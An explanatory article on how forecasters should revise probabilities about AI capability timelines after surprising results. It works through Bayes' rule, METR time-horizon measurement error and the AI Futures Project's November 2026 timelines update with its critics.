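# Updating a Forecast of AI Capabilities After a Surprising Model Release

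## What does it mean for a model release to conflict with a forecast?

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets, and extrapolate trends in computing power or test scores. The RAND Corporation review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that estimates from several of these methods have moved toward earlier dates.

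When a new model is released, evaluators run it on sets of test problems, called benchmarks, and publish the scores. Forecasters can check their estimates against these scores. If a score is far from what a forecaster expected, they have to decide how much to change their mind. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, is a formula for doing this, but it is of little use to someone who never said exactly what they were predicting or which scores would have surprised them.

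### Claims that someone can judge

AI forecasters use "thesis" to mean a claim about AI capabilities that is precise enough for someone to judge it true or false by a given date. "AI will soon do the work of software engineers" is too vague, because two people could watch the same models for a year and still disagree about whether it had come true. The following claim is precise enough because it has a measure, a level, a date and a judge: "By December 31, 2027, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 200 hours for a publicly available model." METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete.

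Even that version is incomplete, because METR may never test the best model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models, because METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. A careful forecaster would add a rule for that case.

The wording of a forecast can matter more than any evidence. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. Framing the question differently under the same definition shifted the answers by another 10 to 15 years. Someone who predicts "human-level AI by 2050" without choosing a definition could count almost any model as confirmation,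 or dismiss it as irrelevant.

### Odds, calibration and the Brier score

After stating a thesis, the forecaster assigns it a probability. It is often convenient to write this probability as odds, the chance that the thesis is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 75% gives odds of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3:1, and a probability of 30% gives odds of 3:7. Odds show some differences more clearly than percentages do. Going from 50% to 51% barely changes the odds, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them, from 49:1 to 99:1.

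A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 30% of the claims they put at 30% come true, and about 80% of those they put at 80%. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a claim put at 30% can come true without the forecast having been a mistake. Checking calibration takes many forecasts whose dates have passed, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

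The Brier score measures the accuracy of a list of forecasts with one number. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each thesis and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thesis came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose 6 theses out of 20 come true. A forecaster who gave 30% to all 20 is perfectly calibrated and scores

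(6 × 0.7² + 14 × 0.3²) / 20 = 0.21.

A colleague divided the same 20 into ten long shots at 10%, of which one came true, and ten toss-ups at 50%, of which five came true. The colleague is perfectly calibrated too, but scores

(1 × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.5²) / 20 = 0.17.

The difference is the reward for telling likely theses from unlikely ones. The Brier score is fair because nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe.

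### Time horizons and doubling times

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses an average of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

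According to the fitted curve, a model with a 10-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert 10 hours. The model itself may need much less time, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates vary widely among tasks near the horizon. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and computers can score them, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for a day.

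Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and forecasters describe the pace by the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. If the best horizon today is *H* and the doubling time is *d*, the horizon after time *t* will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Over one year, the slowest of those rates multiplies the horizon by less than 4, and the fastest by about 17. Much of the argument over AI forecasts is about which of these trends to extend.

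METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while individual horizons could be off by a factor of two or more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the jump from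 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Capability indexes

A capability index is one score per model computed from many benchmarks. It answers a practical problem. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, and two models released far apart may never have taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined the tests together by assuming that each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α, related by

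score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores climb as capability rises past that point. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduced them.

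Only the difference between *C* and *D* enters the equation, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the result. The scale's zero point and unit size are both conventions. The research organization Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index.

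A score of 166 means little on its own, but a gap between two scores can be converted into doublings of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original scale tracks the logarithm of that horizon fairly closely (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion, a rise of about 0.19 units corresponds to one doubling. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, or one doubling roughly every four months.

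A single number averages over a model's strengths and weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra had a higher overall ECI than Fable 5.1, but on software engineering benchmarks alone Lee gives it 164 against Fable 5.1's 167. Whether a thesis about "the best model" holds can therefore depend on which of these scores it uses.

### When a score is surprising

A forecaster who expected 24 hours and sees 40 might be mildly surprised or astonished, depending on their predictive distribution, which is the range of results they expect, with a probability for each part of the range.

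In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40. Cotra therefore gave a one-in-five chance to a year-end figure above 40 hours, so a result just above 40 hours would hardly refute the forecast. Three percentiles don't determine the whole distribution, but if its upper half follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile is about 65 hours and the probability of a result above 100 hours is about 1%, so a result of 100 hours would have seriously conflicted with the forecast.

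A result conflicts with a forecast when it falls in a tail of the predictive distribution, among the extreme values to which the forecaster gave little total probability. Differing from the median is not enough, since nearly every result does. Where the tail begins is a matter of choice (the outer 5% on each side is common), and it is better to choose before the score comes out. Someone who said only that progress would be "fast" has no tails, so they could call the same score a shock or what they expected, and nothing they wrote down would show them to be wrong.

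### The score, the pace and the thesis

A release can conflict with a forecaster's expected score, assumed pace of progress, or thesis, and a conflict with one doesn't imply a conflict with the others.

Cotra's forecast conflicted with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 because time horizons were growing faster than the forecast implied. When Cotra made it, the best measured model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. Reaching 24 hours by the end of 2026 required a doubling time of slightly more than five and a half months. At that rate, a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of about 7 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. That was still below the forecast's 20th percentile for December, so the year-end forecast was not yet wrong. But the horizon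 had more than doubled in under three months, with ten months left in the year, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

The thesis needs to be judged separately because it has its own measure and date. If the thesis is that some model will reach 40 hours by the end of 2027, one release can make it true early, but that wouldn't surprise a forecaster who had put it at 95%. A disappointing release can't make it false while another model still has time to succeed. A record score may also have almost no effect on a thesis about something other than that score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index. A forecaster whose thesis was that AI would meet that standard by now learned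 more from Hong's test than from the index.

### An invented case

In this invented example, the best available model has a time horizon of 10 hours, and a forecaster is considering two trends for the next two years. The horizon doubles every 4 months on the fast trend and every 8 months on the slow one. The forecaster's thesis is that the fast trend is the true one, to which they assign a probability of 30%, with the remaining 70% on the slow trend.

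Four months later a new model comes out and scores 40 hours. The fast trend predicted 20 hours, after one full doubling, and the slow trend predicted 10 × 2^0.5, or about 14 hours, after half a doubling.

The 40-hour result is twice the fast trend's prediction of 20 hours and almost three times the slow trend's prediction of 14. Taken at face value, it means the horizon has doubled twice in four months, a pace the forecaster had not considered. The forecaster can't yet favor the fast trend just because its prediction was closer, since they have stated only a central value for each trend, and a predictive distribution also needs a spread. If good models often have horizons double or half what the trend predicts, 40 hours is an unusual but believable result on the fast trend, but if they are nearly always within a fifth of the prediction, it is close to impossible on either.

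## How far should one surprising result move a probability?

After adding a spread to each trend's prediction, the forecaster in the invented case can use Bayes' rule to turn the 40-hour score into a new probability. The choice of spread can affect that probability as much as the score does.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let *T* stand for the thesis and *E* for the evidence, and read the vertical bar as "given". There are two ways to compute the probability that *T* and *E* are both true. One can start with the probability of the evidence and multiply by the probability of the thesis given the evidence, or start with the thesis and multiply by the probability of the evidence given the thesis. Both routes must give the same number:

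P(*E*) × P(*T* | *E*) = P(*T*) × P(*E* | *T*).

The same holds for the case where the thesis is false:

P(*E*) × P(not *T* | *E*) = P(not *T*) × P(*E* | not *T*).

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(*E*), the overall probability of the evidence, which is often the hardest part to estimate. What remains is Bayes' rule in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior is the probability assigned to a thesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability assigned to it afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the thesis is true, divided by its probability if the thesis is false.

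A surprising result can leave a forecast unchanged. If a score had a 1% chance of occurring whether or not the thesis was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The effect of a given ratio also depends on the forecaster's starting probability. A ratio of 3 raises 50% to 75%, but it raises 5% only to about 14% and 95% to about 98%.

### Solving the invented case

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so they are easiest to measure in doublings from the starting point of 10 hours. The new model's 40 hours is 2 doublings, while the fast trend predicted 1 and the slow trend 0.5.

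Suppose individual models scatter around the true trend in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75 doublings. About two-thirds of models would then land within a factor of 1.7 of the prediction, which is between 12 and 34 hours on the fast trend and between 8 and 24 hours on the slow one.

The height of a bell curve at a distance of *z* standard deviations from its center is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2). The calculation then takes four steps:

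1. On the fast trend, *z* = (2 − 1) / 0.75 = 1.33, and the height is proportional to 0.411.
2. On the slow trend, *z* = (2 − 0.5) / 0.75 = 2, and the height is proportional to 0.135.
3. The likelihood ratio is 0.411 / 0.135, or about 3.0.
4. The prior odds were 3:7, so the posterior odds are 3/7 × 3.0, or about 1.3, which is a probability of 57%.

The forecaster should therefore raise the probability of the fast trend from 30% to 57%. Counting possible worlds gives the same answer. Out of 10,000, 3,000 have the fast trend and 7,000 have the slow one. In about 66 of the fast worlds and 50 of the slow ones, the new model scores within about 1.5 hours of 40. The forecaster must be in one of those 116 worlds, and 57% of them are fast.

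Using the chance of a score of 40 hours *or more* is a common mistake that overstates the evidence for the fast trend. That chance is 9.1% on the fast trend and 2.3% on the slow one, a ratio of 4, which would take the forecaster to 63%. But the forecaster knows the score was 40, and many of the higher scores included in those chances would have been stronger evidence for the fast trend.

### The assumed scatter decides the update

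The example has so far assumed a standard deviation of 0.75 doublings without justifying it. If the standard deviation is instead 1.5 doublings, the score lies 0.67 standard deviations from the fast prediction and 1 from the slow one. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.3, and the forecaster's probability rises only from 30% to 36%.

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a short formula shows why. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

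(gap between the two predictions) × (distance of the score from their midpoint) / σ².

Here the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 0.5 × 1.25 / σ², where σ is the scatter. Because σ is squared, doubling the scatter divides the logarithm by four. Two trends with similar predictions are also hard to separate with one release. After four months the fast and slow trends differ by half a doubling, which is less than the ordinary scatter. After a year they would differ by one and a half doublings.

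The size of the update also depends on the shape of the scatter. Under a normal distribution, very large deviations are almost impossible. The Student *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a similar central peak but much heavier tails, so large deviations are rare but plausible. With the same scale of 0.75 doublings, its height at *z* is proportional to (1 + *z*²/3)^(−2). The likelihood ratio is then 2.1, and the forecaster moves to 48%.

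| Assumed scatter, in doublings | Chance beforehand of 40 hours or more | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.25 | about 1 in 100,000 | 22,000 | 99.99% |
| Normal, 0.75 | 4% | 3.0 | 57% |
| Student *t*, 0.75 | 9% | 2.1 | 48% |
| Normal, 1.5 | 19% | 1.3 | 36% |

Heavy tails also make a score of 160 hours weaker evidence than a score of 40 hours. The likelihood ratio for 160 hours is only 1.7, whereas normal scatter of 0.75 would give a ratio of 18 and raise the probability to 88%. The ratio is low because 160 hours is so far above both predictions that it would be an outlier on either trend. With heavy tails, no single score, however high, could raise this forecaster's probability above about 48%.

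All four rows describe the same forecaster, the same two trends and the same score, so someone who picks the scatter after seeing the result can reach almost any conclusion they like. The forecaster should measure how far earlier models fell from the trend and fix the scatter before the release. The narrowest scatter is hard to defend for time horizons, because the errors that ErnestScribbler found in individual horizons can amount to a whole doubling even without any real difference between models.

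### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the release, the forecaster can work out what they would believe after each possible outcome. Suppose that they will learn only whether the new model scores above 20 hours. With normal scatter of 0.75 doublings, the chance of that is 50% on the fast trend and 25% on the slow one, or 33% overall. A score above 20 hours would raise their probability of the fast trend to 46%, and a score below it would lower the probability to 22%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, comes back to the starting point:

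33% × 46% + 67% × 22% = 30%.

This is true for any evidence and any thesis. In symbols,

P(*T*) = P(*E*) × P(*T* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*T* | not *E*).

Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster expects to hold later, or one of the numbers is wrong. Forecasters call this rule conservation of expected evidence.

Under this rule, a forecaster can't hold 30% while expecting, on average, to hold 50% after the next release, because any reason to expect the rise is already a reason to be at 50%. They also can't treat a high score as support for fast progress and a low score as irrelevant. If a score above 20 hours would raise the probability, a score below 20 hours has to lower it. The two changes can differ in size. In the example, a fall of 8 points is twice as likely as a rise of 16, so the forecaster can reasonably think their estimate will probably fall,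 even though the average change they expect is zero.

A large revision doesn't break the rule if the forecaster thought the evidence was unlikely. If they were 90% sure of a result, seeing it can't raise their forecast probability by much, because a 10-point rise would have to be balanced by a 90-point fall if the result didn't occur.

### Several scores from one release

A developer releasing a model usually publishes scores on many benchmarks at once, and counting each as a separate piece of evidence can overstate how much they show together. Suppose the new model takes five tests and each score, converted into doublings, also comes out at 2. Each score has a likelihood ratio of 3.04 on its own. Multiplying the five ratios gives about 260, which would raise the forecaster's probability from 30% to 99%.

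Multiplying is valid only if the scores are independent once we know which trend is true. If we knew the fast trend was true, for example, learning one score would not help us predict the other four. Scores from the same model are far from independent in this sense, because a training run that went unusually well or had an unusually large budget raises all five. Ho and colleagues could build a capability index only because a single number per model reproduces much of its performance across dozens of benchmarks.

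Let ρ be the correlation between any two of the scores' deviations from the trend. The average of *n* such scores then has a variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If ρ is 0.8 and *n* is 5, this comes to 0.84σ², only slightly less than the variance of a single score. The five scores together have a likelihood ratio of 3.8, which moves the forecaster to 62%. The first test took them from 30% to 57%, and the other four add five points. A hundred tests would move them only to 63%, because averaging removes the quirks of individual benchmarks but not the luck that affects all of one model's scores.

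An equally high score from a different developer's model would be stronger evidence than any number of extra tests on the first model. If the two models' deviations were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 3.04 squared, or about 9, and the forecaster's probability would rise to 80%. Full independence is also unlikely here, since developers use similar chips and learn from each other's methods. Ten news articles about one score add no evidence beyond the score itself.

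### When the result was improbable on every hypothesis

A likelihood ratio compares hypotheses with each other, so it can be enormous even when both fit badly. In the first row of the table, where the scatter is 0.25 doublings, a 40-hour score lies 4 standard deviations above the fast trend's prediction and 6 above the slow trend's. Bayes' rule gives the fast trend a probability of 99.99%. But even if the fast trend were true, the chance of a score that high would be only about 1 in 30,000. A forecaster who sees such an unlikely result should question the assumptions behind the calculation before becoming almost certain of the fast trend.

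Statisticians call this problem model misspecification, meaning that the truth is not among the possibilities considered. One defense is to reserve some probability from the start for the model being wrong. Suppose the forecaster reserves 10% and splits the rest between the trends in the old proportion, 27% fast and 63% slow. They have little idea what to expect if the model is wrong, so they spread the 10% evenly over the range from 0 to 4 doublings, or 10 to 160 hours.

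With scatter of 0.25, the 40-hour score now raises the probability of "my model is wrong" from 10% to 99% and lowers that of the fast trend from 27% to under 1%, so the reserve reverses the conclusion. With the larger scatter of 0.75, "my model is wrong" rises only to 19%, and the fast trend rises to 46%. A small reserve therefore does little harm when the model is roughly right and prevents a very confident mistake when it isn't.

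The forecaster then knows that something is wrong, but not what. They may only need to change the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. For example, the scatter may be wider than they thought, or the doubling time may be 2 months instead of 4. Or the model's structure may be wrong. Both trends assume a constant doubling time, for instance, and progress may no longer have one.

A forecaster who thinks of a new hypothesis because of a surprising score should start from the probability they would have given it before seeing the score. For example, a trend with a 2-month doubling time fits the score perfectly, because it predicts exactly 2 doublings in 4 months. If its earlier probability was 5%, then with scatter of 0.75 the score raises it to 19%, still well below the probability of the fast trend.

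### The AI Futures Project's update of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, faced this problem in November 2026. Its mathematical model of how AI will automate AI research had given very little probability to what the group then learned. The surprise came from a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, rather than from a model release. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from the report that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is close to 2^0.8. That put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

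The prior was less than three months old. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They had just changed how their forecasting model worked. The earlier version used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, but nobody knew what time horizon corresponded to that point, or whether any did. They now preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimated how long uplift minus 1 takes to double and extended that trend.

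Even the most aggressive version of the model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, gave a probability of less than 4% to AI speeding up overall progress by 1.7x or more in November. The forecaster in the invented case, using normal scatter of 0.75, gave about the same probability to a score of 40 hours or more.

The model simulates many futures, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. In response to METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues left the model and its ranges of values unchanged, discarded every simulated future that did not match the estimate, and looked at what happened next in the rest. This applies Bayes' rule by counting, just like keeping the 116 worlds out of 10,000.

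They cared most about the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In the simulated futures with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

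Adding a second condition, that the speed-up from AI had been 1.2x in May 2026, moved the predicted dates later. The first condition, a speed-up of 1.7x in November, fixed the size of the speed-up but not its growth rate. In most of the simulated futures that met the first condition, the speed-up was growing faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, so the second condition removed them and left the slower ones. A second measurement of the same quantity can partly reverse an update, even when both measurements are higher than anyone expected a year earlier.

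The paper also includes several simpler extrapolations that don't depend on the full model. One projects research taste forward, meaning skill at judging which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
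| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Taking everything together, every author forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), would arrive before 2028. The METR report influenced them more than anything else.

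The agreement among the five methods in the table is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because much of their input comes from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress is unrepresentative, or if METR misjudged it, several of the dates will be wrong at once.

### Why they also suspected the model

Filtering is correct if the model is right, but the under-4% figure was a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues then looked for what had gone wrong, considering different parameter values and changes to the model's structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

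The filter can keep only futures that the model was able to produce. In the median surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That was how the model usually reached a 1.7x speed-up, and it was part of the reason its SAR date was earlier than the simple extrapolation's. If AI sped up Anthropic in some other way, the surviving futures match November's number for the wrong reason, and that error carries into their predictions for 2027. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than Davidson had thought. In a revision six days later, Davidson added that the cause might be a stronger boost to coding than expected, better performance at research, or something else.

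A model's structure can shift its forecast by years. In February 2026, METR published a model by Thomas Kwa that reduced the AI Futures model to 8 parameters. Kwa's model predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

A second weakness is that the filter treats 1.7x as though METR had measured it exactly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x with other developers' models included. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

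A better filter would keep every simulated future and weight it by how probable METR's estimate would be in that future. Because the model had assigned small speed-ups far more probability than large ones, many futures with a speed-up of 1.3x or 1.4x would keep substantial weight, and the predicted dates would move later. How much later would again depend on the assumed scatter in METR's estimate.

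The authors acknowledged that their modeling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The table partly supports this, because the straight-line extrapolation assumes no further acceleration from automation and still puts SAR in 2027. That date doesn't depend on their model of automation, though it could still be wrong if they misestimated recent progress.

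### Objections to the update

Much of the criticism concerned how much of the acceleration came from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then had second thoughts. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as a main cause, but it had not ruled out experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its usual trend would speed up progress by 1.24x with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli considers such growth extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli expects AI and experimental compute to be about equally important. If so, AI would contribute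 a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2) to a doubled pace, rather than 1.7.

Faster progress is strong evidence of AI-driven acceleration only if it would have been unlikely without that acceleration. The more experimental compute grew, the more likely faster progress was anyway, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

Tadepalli also doubts how much AI helps individual researchers. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. In Greenblatt's model, making researchers 7 times faster speeds up overall progress by about 1.6x, because progress also depends on computing power. But Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers 7 times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount,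 or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that those answers imply researchers working about 1.3 times faster and an overall speed-up of only 1.10x to 1.12x.

That figure is probably too low for AI's whole contribution, because the researchers compared the latest AI with an older model rather than with no AI. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. The polls at Anthropic are weak evidence in the other direction, and METR gave them little weight. Tadepalli's experience shows how such answers can be too high. AI cut one review from a working week to eight hours, but that was a burst of work on one task, and it would be a mistake to apply the ratio to a whole job.

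Davidson partly answers skeptics about AI's contribution by dividing the process by which AI improves AI into three stages: better models supply more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to raise their estimate of the strength of at least one stage. Those who doubt that AI supplied much extra labor should conclude that each unit of effort yields more progress than they thought, which also makes future acceleration more likely. This argument works against someone who questions only the labor figures, but less well against the point about experimental compute. Extra computing power comes from outside the three stages, so it could explain faster progress even if none of them is stronger than before.

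Another objection is that even if AI soon automates AI research, TED-AI may not follow quickly. The probability of TED-AI before 2028 is the probability of SAR by then, multiplied by the probability that TED-AI follows in time. Tadepalli argues that METR's report is evidence only about the first factor. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often doubt the second, because they think AI will need data from fields outside AI research that are slow to supply it. The report has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question. Davidson partly disagrees, because progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power stopping it. In Davidson's view, this rules out the strongest claims that such shortages will block acceleration, though they could still begin to matter later. But this is evidence about whether AI research will keep accelerating, and it has little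 bearing on how quickly AI can get data from fields such as medicine or law.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks that AI completes in practice. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmark scores gave time horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100 for both companies. A constant gap would not count against the November update, which depends on the rate of progress and not on the length of task AI can handle today. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That slower growth is harder to reconcile with SAR in early 2027, because the speed-up was supposed to be growing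 during those months.

Google's recovery also suggests that AI assistance is not the main driver of progress. Tadepalli had dismissed Google DeepMind, believing that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but its new Gemini models then did very well on benchmarks. If AI assistance were the main driver, a company with weaker AI should have struggled to catch up. The inference is loose because, as Tadepalli concedes, DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

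Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the revisions went in the right direction but that some people took them too far. Mowshowitz put SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and called it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no significant chance. The complaint was mainly about timing. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development, and Mowshowitz asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. By conservation of expected evidence, anyone who expected METR to confirm the companies' accounts should have made most of the revision months earlier and changed their forecast only a little after the report.

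## How much can one model's score be trusted?

In the invented case, the size of the update depended on the assumed scatter of 0.75 doublings around each trend. Part of that scatter is real, because some training runs go better than others. The rest is measurement error, since the same model would have scored differently with other tasks, other human testers or another formula. For the best recent models, measurement error alone can exceed 0.75 doublings.

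### How METR fits a time horizon

The test set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. To turn a model's successes and failures into a time horizon, METR assumes that the model completes a task of length *t* with probability

p(*t*) = S(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)).

S is the same kind of S-shaped function as in the capability index. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside it is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the model's actual results most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates the fit.

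Setting the probability to 80% gives the 80% time horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% and 80% horizons were about 12 hours and about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. This shallow curve also predicts a one-in-five chance of success on a 100-hour task, although METR had no tasks that long.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, and refits the curve to each one. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

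Running the model more often on the same tasks hardly narrows this interval, because repeated runs usually give the same result. Fithian and Drew Nguyen calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. METR therefore needs more tasks to narrow the interval.

### Why the best models have the widest intervals

Cotra gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than 12-fold range. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires both tasks it usually completes and tasks it usually fails. METR had few tasks that were hard enough for Opus 4.6. Only 31 would take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people completing just 5 of those and estimated the rest. If a bootstrap draw leaves out several of the long tasks the model failed, the fitted horizon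 can rise far beyond the longest task in the set.

If errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is about 3.9 standard deviations wide. Dividing the interval's width in doublings by 3.9 therefore gives the error's standard deviation in doublings, the same unit as the scatter in the invented case.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Standard deviation, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
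| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 0.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 0.9 |

For Opus 4.6, one standard deviation is nearly a factor of two. The interval extends about two and a half doublings above the estimate but only a little over one below it. METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter, as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR posted an early figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The invented 40-hour score would be well above that limit.

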